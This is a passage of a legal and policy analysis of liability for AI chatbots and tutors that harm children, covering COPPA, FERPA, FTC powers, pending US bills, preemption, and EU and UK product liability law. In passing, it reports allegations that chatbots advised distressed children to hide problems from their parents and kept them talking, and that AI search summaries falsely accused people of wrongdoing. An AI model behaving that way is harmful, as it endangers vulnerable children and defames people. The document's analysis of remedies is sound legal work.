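Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, warns that broad restrictions could deprive teenagers of tools they use for homework, search and advice. It objects most to laws that bar minors entirely, arguing that such bans let companies avoid making their products safer as long as children stay out. It prefers a separate version for under-18s that limits only harmful features.

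Adam's Law mostly follows that advice, since children can still use a chatbot, within limits, and it can still give them age-appropriate information about abuse or bullying. But an operator that excludes minors has far fewer duties. It must check ages and publish how it does so, while an operator that admits children must also do risk assessments, build parental controls and eventually pay for audits. Some companies will find it cheaper to turn children away. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, which should make small vendors less likely to exclude children.

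Age checks also raise privacy concerns. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress told Transformer that a company cannot verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy. New York has tried to reduce the intrusion by requiring companies to delete age data after checking it and to offer a method that does not rely on government identification. The objection is weaker in schools, which already know their pupils' ages.

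The time limits may be a greater problem for schools. If an AI tutor counts as a companion chatbot, a pupil in California could reach the two-hour daily limit during a long project, and a teacher could not lift it because only a parent can change the setting. Vendors can avoid this by building tutors that stick to the subject and do not act like friends, which would also remove much of the danger. Some pupils would lose a patient listener, which could matter a lot to a child with no adult to confide in. But the chatbots in the lawsuits were patient listeners too, and the families say these chatbots kept the conversation going when a child needed a person.

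## Federal children's privacy law, consumer protection and pending bills

Congress has not passed a law on what a chatbot may tell a child. The federal statutes that apply to school software mostly protect children's data, and government agencies enforce them, so an injured student's family can use them only indirectly. Several bills would change that, while other proposals could remove state-law claims that families have now.

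### What COPPA covers and leaves out

The children's privacy law COPPA applies to companies whose websites or online services are aimed at children under 13, and to companies that actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These companies must get consent from a parent, or sometimes from the school. They must also tell parents what they collect, let parents review and delete the data, and keep it secure.

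If a nine-year-old tells an AI tutor that nobody at school likes her, and the tutor advises her not to bother her parents about it, COPPA governs whether the vendor had consent to collect her message, how long it may keep it and who else may see it. The Act does not cover the advice, and it would not cover the data either if she were 13.

Enforcement has also focused on how companies handle children's data rather than on what their products say to children. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete data.

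The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said disclosing the data to train AI is not integral. Companies must also have a written security programme and retention policy, and may not keep children's data indefinitely. The rule now covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints.

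The retention limit protects privacy, but it could also lead a vendor to delete the conversations a family needs as evidence. Parents who suspect harm should ask the company in writing to preserve the conversations. Parents of children under 13 can also use their right to review the data, which may be much quicker than waiting for discovery.

Families cannot sue under COPPA because Congress did not include a private right of action. It gave enforcement to the FTC, some other federal agencies and state attorneys general. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have refused to infer a private right of action unless Congress clearly intended one.

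Families can sometimes sue over the same conduct under state law. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), children alleged that Google had tracked them on YouTube for advertising without their parents' consent. The Ninth Circuit held that COPPA did not preempt their state-law claims, because the statute displaces only state rules inconsistent with it. A family could also offer a COPPA violation as evidence of negligence, but proving a privacy violation does little to show why a child became ill.

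### Student records under FERPA

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA, 1974) applies to schools that receive money from the Department of Education. Parents can see their child's education records, and the school generally needs consent to disclose them. The school can share records with a vendor without consent if the vendor does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the vendor uses the records.

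Families cannot sue under FERPA either. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Act creates no rights that individuals can enforce under Section 1983. Families can complain to the Department of Education, whose most severe penalty is to withdraw a school's federal funding. That penalty is too drastic to be a realistic threat in a case about one child's use of a chatbot.

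FERPA is more useful for getting transcripts. Unlike COPPA, it covers teenagers, and a school must let parents see records within 45 days of a request. But a chat may not count as an education record, because the school, or someone acting for it, must "maintain" such a record. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that homework papers did not become education records just because classmates graded them, and suggested that "maintain" implies keeping something on file. A Gemini app conversation that administrators can export is therefore more likely to qualify than a search history that the school cannot open, as Emma's parents say was the case with AI Mode.

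### The FTC's wider powers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices by businesses and protects consumers of all ages. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

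The unfairness test fits school software rather well, because a pupil cannot avoid a feature that neither the pupil nor the school can turn off. The FTC has also used the test against default settings. In 2022 it alleged that the maker of *Fortnite* acted unfairly by leaving live voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers, which let strangers bully or harass some of them. The company settled and agreed to turn chat off by default for both groups. The FTC could make a similar argument about an AI feature that a company switches on for children, but it would have to show that the AI was likely to cause substantial injury.

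A successful FTC case would probably change the product without compensating the child. A first violation of Section 5 does not usually carry a civil penalty, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way to win money for consumers directly in court. Families cannot sue under Section 5 themselves.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how chatbot makers limit harm to children, as Bloomberg Government reported the following month. The agency ordered seven companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from users' engagement and comply with COPPA. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

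The FTC had not published a report of its findings by early December 2026. It took almost four years to publish the results of a similar study of social media and video companies that it began in 2020. A report could help families show what companies knew about the risks, but someone injured now may have to sue before it appears.

### Requests to investigate Google

In May 2025, Google began offering Gemini to under-13s whose parents manage their accounts through its Family Link service. EPIC's *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025), a letter to the FTC also signed by the children's advocacy group Fairplay and dozens of other organisations, argued that this broke COPPA. Google had emailed parents that Gemini would soon be available and that they could turn it off, but the groups said that adding a chatbot was a material change in how Google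 collected children's data, so it needed parents' consent first.

Google will probably argue that parents consented when they set up the accounts. Whether that consent covered a chatbot depends on what Google told them at the time. The groups have the better argument if the original notice described only ordinary apps, because a child may tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. But Family Link accounts are for home use, so a ruling on them would not settle what schools can consent to. No FTC action on the letter had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

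Pressure from Congress has grown since Google extended Gemini in schools. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company in October to explain its research. *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026) reports that House Democrats Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal led nearly 40 members of Congress in asking the Justice Department and the FTC on 1 December to investigate Google's school policy.

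Democrats have called for a Justice Department investigation of Google over antitrust tactics and student safety, according to Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026). In their letter, they accuse Google of using its dominance in search to "coerce schools" into accepting its AI tutoring feature, Guided Learning, ahead of competitors' products, ABC News reported. They also object that Google is treating students "as guinea pigs" because it is still refining the feature.

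The antitrust theory resembles a claim of illegal tying, in which a seller with market power requires customers to take one product to get another. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, which would help prove market power. Google would argue that Search and its AI are now a single product, so there is no tying. A successful case could force Google to offer schools a search engine without AI, but it would do little for an injured child, because private antitrust damages cover only harm to "business or property". The agencies do not have to act on such letters.

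### The bills on liability and child safety

Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The table shows each bill's stage in early December 2026.

| Bill | Stage | Who could sue, and for what | School products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | In the Senate, with no committee vote reported | Injured people and federal and state attorneys general could sue developers, and sometimes deployers, over defective AI systems | Probably covered, since the bill applies to AI systems generally |
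| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | No new right to sue, but companies would lose the Section 230 defence in claims involving their generative AI | Covered if they use generative AI |
| GUARD Act | Before the full Senate since May 2026 | Attorneys general could sue chatbot companies over age checks, disclosures and companions for minors | Depends on whether the tool counts as a companion |
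| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate version | Through committee in August 2026 | Government enforcers could sue social media platforms that fail to take reasonable care to avoid harming minors | Mostly outside |
| KIDS Act, the House package | Passed the House in June 2026 | Government enforcers could sue over several duties, including telling users that a chatbot is AI | Chatbots may be covered |
| Children's privacy update (COPPA 2.0) | Not enacted, though the Senate passed a version in 2024 | The FTC and state attorneys general could sue over data taken from under-17s | Covered, but a school agreement might replace parental consent |

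The AI LEAD Act is the only one of these bills that would give injured students a new right to sue. Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. Its prospects in the next Congress are uncertain, partly because Durbin is retiring.

A plaintiff could win by proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care in the design, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise, or sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The design claim would require proof of carelessness, but the defective-product claim is close to strict liability.

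The bill divides responsibility between developers and "deployers", the businesses or bodies that use an AI system. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. For tutoring software, the main dispute would be whether a vendor's standing instructions and filters are a substantial modification. A vendor that gives the model a name, a personality and a teaching method has arguably made one.

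A deployer may also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the money from the developer (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). If a small company built its own tutor and then went bankrupt, as AllHere did, a family might argue that the school district was the deployer and should pay. California's districts could probably invoke the state's immunity in federal court, but districts in most other states might not have that protection.

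The bill would also help districts by making contract terms between developers and deployers unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. A clause capping a vendor's liability at one year's fees would clearly be open to challenge. The same rule protects consumers, so a company could not use its terms of service to keep a family out of court.

Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the Act would give plaintiffs four years to sue, with extra protection for minors, and would apply to harm that happened before it became law. The firm thinks applying the Act retroactively raises due process concerns. Courts usually uphold retroactive civil laws that have a rational purpose, so the objection may delay claims more than defeat them.

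A new right to sue would not by itself remove the Section 230 defence, but Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act was meant to. He tried to pass it in 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it, according to Nolan. The bill would have let civil claims and criminal charges proceed where the underlying conduct involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. For a family like Emma's, that would end the argument over who wrote the reply and save perhaps a year of litigation. It would not help the family in *M.C.*, whose child found pornography on ordinary websites. The wording was also broad enough to worry platforms that use generative AI only as a minor feature. Even if Congress revived the bill, companies could still raise a First Amendment defence.

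Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the GUARD Act, also from Hawley and Blumenthal, regulates access. As introduced in 2025, it would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors and required them to verify users' ages, with penalties enforced by government lawyers. The committee reported the bill on 11 May 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026).

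The digital rights group EFF says the revised bill defines "AI companion" more narrowly but still leaves it unclear which products are covered. It also objects that the permitted age checks still depend on a person's real identity, for example through bank records. The unclear definition matters more for schools, because they already know how old their pupils are. A friendly AI tutor that remembers each pupil's troubles might count as a companion, in which case the bill would bar children from using it at all.

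The Senate and House disagree about how much to demand of platforms. The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Its version of the Kids Online Safety Act omits the duty of care that is central to the Senate version. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

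On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The bill's duty to use "reasonable care" falls on social media platforms (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026), so it would mostly not apply to school chatbots. The committee also unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz, Targeted News Service reported.

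The children's privacy update would extend COPPA's protection to teenagers under 17, which would have included Emma. The version the Senate passed in 2024 also let the FTC waive the parental consent requirement for a company that had a written agreement with the school. House negotiators added privacy provisions to their own package in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Like COPPA, the update would regulate data, so injury law would still cover a chatbot's advice.

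### Who can override state law

Since families depend mostly on state law, federal preemption could matter more to them than any of these bills. Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot cope with different rules in every state. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that the many state chatbot bills could create a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children well. Such a patchwork would burden a small tutoring vendor. But manufacturers have always faced different injury laws in different states, so the case for preempting detailed chatbot rules is stronger than the case for preempting ordinary negligence claims.

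President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order directed officials drafting a federal bill not to propose preempting state child-safety protections. That exception covered only the proposed bill and did not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

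An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, has argued this repeatedly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, so the FTC's claim is a weak basis for dismissing an injury suit. Colorado rewrote its Act in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. States have largely continued regulating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

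Only Congress could settle the matter. In June the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act and other online safety laws in return for a federal block on state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The House left AI preemption out of the KIDS Act, but PYMNTS reported that Senate negotiators were expected to take up preemption again.

The leading narrower proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. An early draft would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill itself would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, and protections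 for minors. On 19 November Trahan proposed also preserving any state law more protective than the federal one. The bill lapses with the others in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new House, which Democrats will control.

Families would keep all their present claims if Congress does nothing, and nearly all of them under the FRONTIER Act. Emma's product liability, negligence and fraud claims come from general law, and California's companion chatbot law protects minors. But families might lose evidence under the Act, because fewer developers would have to publish safety information or report incidents to a state. A vendor might also claim to be a "developer" to escape state rules, and courts would have to decide what that word covers.

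A sweeping ban on state AI regulation would be far more dangerous to injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during a procedure on his heart. A federal statute barred states from adding different "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this word included the duties juries enforce in injury suits. If Congress used similar language about AI without protecting injury claims, Google could argue that a jury verdict against Gemini's design was a forbidden state requirement.

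A clause that preserves injury claims would help, but courts might still reject some of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no driver's-side airbag. The federal safety statute expressly preserved such lawsuits, but the Supreme Court still rejected hers because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal law let companies choose how to protect children from chatbots, a company could argue that the law likewise bars lawsuits over its choice not to alert parents.

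An exception for child safety could also be too narrow. If it covered only statutes written for minors, it would preserve a claim under California's chatbot law but might not preserve a negligence claim, because negligence law protects people of every age. Families would be safest if the exception named both kinds of claim. Under a rule that preserves only stronger state laws, judges would have to compare very different protections. If a state required parental alerts and federal law required crisis-line messages, for example, neither would obviously be stronger.

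## Liability law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has already made software a product in injury law, as the AI LEAD Act would do in the United States. It did so in a revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under national laws based on a 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

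AI products change often, so the cut-off date will cause disputes. An update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release under the directive. Replacing the model behind a chatbot could well qualify, while a small change to its filters probably would not.

### Whether a harmful answer is a defect

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, even when it runs on a remote server, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A tutoring vendor therefore cannot avoid liability by calling its tool a service. Like American strict liability, the directive does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless.

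The vendor also cannot avoid liability simply by blaming the developer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, though not for money they lose. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a component. Neither company can use contract terms to limit its liability to an injured child.

Recital 13, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the directive's purpose, poses a difficulty for students. It states that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that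 the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as American judges have held about books.

A vendor would compare its tutor's answer to the horseradish column. A family could reply that the software, not a person, composed the answer while a child was using it, so a dangerous answer is a failure of the software. The family's argument seems better. The directive expressly covers AI systems, and a language model does little except produce information, so the directive would hardly apply to chatbots if their output never counted. But the Court of Justice has not decided the point, and national courts may disagree until it does.

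The family's argument is stronger if the AI tutor regularly does something harmful, such as encouraging distressed children to hide their illness, because the problem is then how the system treats its users. If a chemistry tutor once gives a pupil the wrong quantity of acid, the vendor can call that an error of fact. On either view, a pupil has no claim for a wrong answer that only lowers an exam grade, because the directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damaged property and lost data.

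### Psychological harm and the burden of proof

Personal injury under the directive includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, an extension listed in MLGTS's *New rules on product liability* (2024). The recitals call for a medical certificate and harm serious enough to affect the person's general health. Emma's illness should qualify if her doctors confirm it. A child who was merely upset by the pictures at Delevan Drive would probably get no compensation. Each member state decides whether to compensate pain and distress.

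A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the specific needs of the product's intended users, so a tutor sold for nine-year-olds must meet a higher standard than an office assistant.

Courts in most of Europe give claimants much less access to a company's documents than American courts do. The directive narrows that gap by letting a judge order a company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

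The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

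The rule on complexity could help families most. The recitals give two examples of complex cases, one where the claimant must link a medicine to an illness and one where the claimant could prove the link only by explaining how an AI system works internally. A chatbot case resembles both, but the family would still need evidence, such as a psychiatrist's opinion, that the chatbot was a likely cause.

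### States that miss the deadline

Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria had consulted on its bill until 12 November but had not yet sent it to parliament. Until a late state implements the directive, injured people cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A family might also claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline, but that would mean a second lawsuit.

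### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German courts have also had to decide whose words an AI search feature produces, the question that Section 230 raises in the United States. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google in case 26 O 869/26. Google's AI Overviews had confused a publishing house with unrelated companies and said that it ran subscription traps and changed its name to avoid identification.

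German courts normally require a search engine to act on a harmful result only after someone points out an obvious violation. The judges held that this protection did not apply, because an AI Overview is Google's own statement. The overview answered the search in its own words and order, beginning with "Yes", and asserted connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the feature and its algorithms, and could have compared the summary with its sources.

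Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are generally liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it, and that a summary everyone had to check would be of little use. The judges also worried that victims would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusation.

The court accepted that Google could rely on freedom of expression but gave it little weight, reasoning that an AI system's opinion comes from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. Justice Barrett expressed a similar doubt in *Moody*, but the German judges could weigh the two interests against each other without first deciding whether the output was speech.

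The ruling is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). Google has to stop making the claims or risk a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, but it does not have to pay damages. Reuters reported on 12 June that Google would appeal (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). There was no public report of an appeal decision by early December.

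A second court has since applied the same reasoning to AI Mode, the feature Emma used. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a 24 September order by a regional court in Aachen. AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor told Google the day he found out, but Google declined to act. The court remarked that Google could have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

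A Berlin court took the opposite view four days after the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The judges thought an ordinary user would see the summaries as a new format for search results, whose content depended on what other people had published. The conflict between the rulings is narrower than it looks, because the Berlin court was deciding whether the search engine had used the trade marks in its own commercial communication, and nobody in that case complained that the AI had invented the comparisons.

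The Munich reasoning would directly help a student whom an AI search feature falsely accused of a crime. It would also help a student who fell ill, by weakening the argument that the words came from somebody else. But it could hurt a claim under the directive, because if the reply is Google's own statement, Google can argue that it is information, not a product. A family therefore has reason to also bring an ordinary negligence claim under national law.

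The Product Liability Directive's presumptions do not apply to negligence claims. An AI Liability Directive would have made those claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. His colleagues are divided over reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse because it was innovative. The comparison works less well for injured children than for other victims, because the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger.

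### What the AI Act requires in education

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to risk. It classes four uses in education as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes includes using the results to steer a pupil's learning. An AI tutor that marks answers and chooses the next lesson is therefore probably high-risk, while a chatbot that helps with an essay probably is not. If a school used a general chatbot to grade essays, it might take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

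Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and manage risks, including risks to under-18s. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and similar uses.

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned most emotion recognition in schools. It has also banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious.

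The EU AI Act gives an injured student no claim for damages. The Munich judges noted that it adds only a right to complain to the supervising authority to the remedies that already exist. The Act can still help a claimant indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective. Families cannot use the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in this way until December 2027.

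### Emma's case under EU rules

Emma's conversations took place too early for the directive to apply. If she instead lived in a member state that had implemented it and used a version of AI Mode released in 2027, her parents would not have to argue over whether AI Mode was a product, as they do in California, although Google would say that its replies were information. They would need a diagnosis, and could ask the court to order Google to produce the transcripts. If Google refused, the court would presume a defect. To prove cause, they might need to show only that AI Mode was a likely cause of her illness. Google would owe the full damages even if the school's misdirected alerts had contributed, whereas in California the school's share of the fault could reduce them.

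The directive makes the claim easier to win, but gives a company less reason to fear it. A win in California would probably be worth much more, because a jury there can award large sums for distress, and punitive damages if it finds fraud. European judges usually award far less for distress, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. California's discovery rules would also give the parents broader access to Google's internal emails.

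### School standards in the United Kingdom

The revised directive does not bind Great Britain, which has left the EU. The Department for Education published product safety standards for generative AI in English schools in January 2025 and expanded them a year later. They cover filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. The 2026 version added mental health, emotional dependence, manipulation and pupils losing practice in thinking. Under the standards, a product should detect signs of distress, direct the pupil to human help and alert the school's safeguarding staff.

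The standards are guidance, so breaking them does not by itself entitle a pupil to compensation. A school can make them binding on a vendor by contract, and a family can cite them as evidence of what a careful school or vendor would have done. British courts are more open than American ones to claims about teaching. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld a claim over an educational psychologist's failure to diagnose a girl's dyslexia. That case involved a professional's judgement of one child, so it may not help a pupil whose AI tutor explained fractions badly.

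### Chatbots under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search services, online pornography, and services that let users share content with each other. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, confirmed that the Act can cover generative AI in all three categories. It therefore applies to Google's AI Mode, as part of a search service, and to apps on which users publish their own chatbots. An AI tutor that only replies to one pupil and does not search the web is generally outside the Act, even though it may pose the same danger.

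In February 2026 the UK government promised to extend the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. It used the Crime and Policing Bill to seek a power for ministers to do this by regulation. Illegal content includes encouraging suicide or serious self-harm, but would not normally include advice to hide an illness from one's parents. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but the Act gives injured children no general right to sue for damages.

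### Whether software is a product in British law

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products and already covers injury to a person's mental condition. But it defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and goods normally means physical things. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), an appeal judge suggested that a program on a disk could count as goods while the program alone could not. A chatbot that a pupil uses through a browser is therefore probably not a product under the Act.

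A family could argue that a school laptop with a dangerous chatbot built in is a defective product. This argument would be stronger for a chatbot built into a Chromebook than for one on a website. Without it, the family would have to prove negligence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987 in 2025, partly because of AI and software.

Northern Ireland is an exception because its post-Brexit arrangements keep it aligned with EU product liability law. The revised directive should therefore apply there once the UK implements it. A pupil in Belfast could then have a strict liability claim over an AI tutor that a pupil in Bristol would not have.
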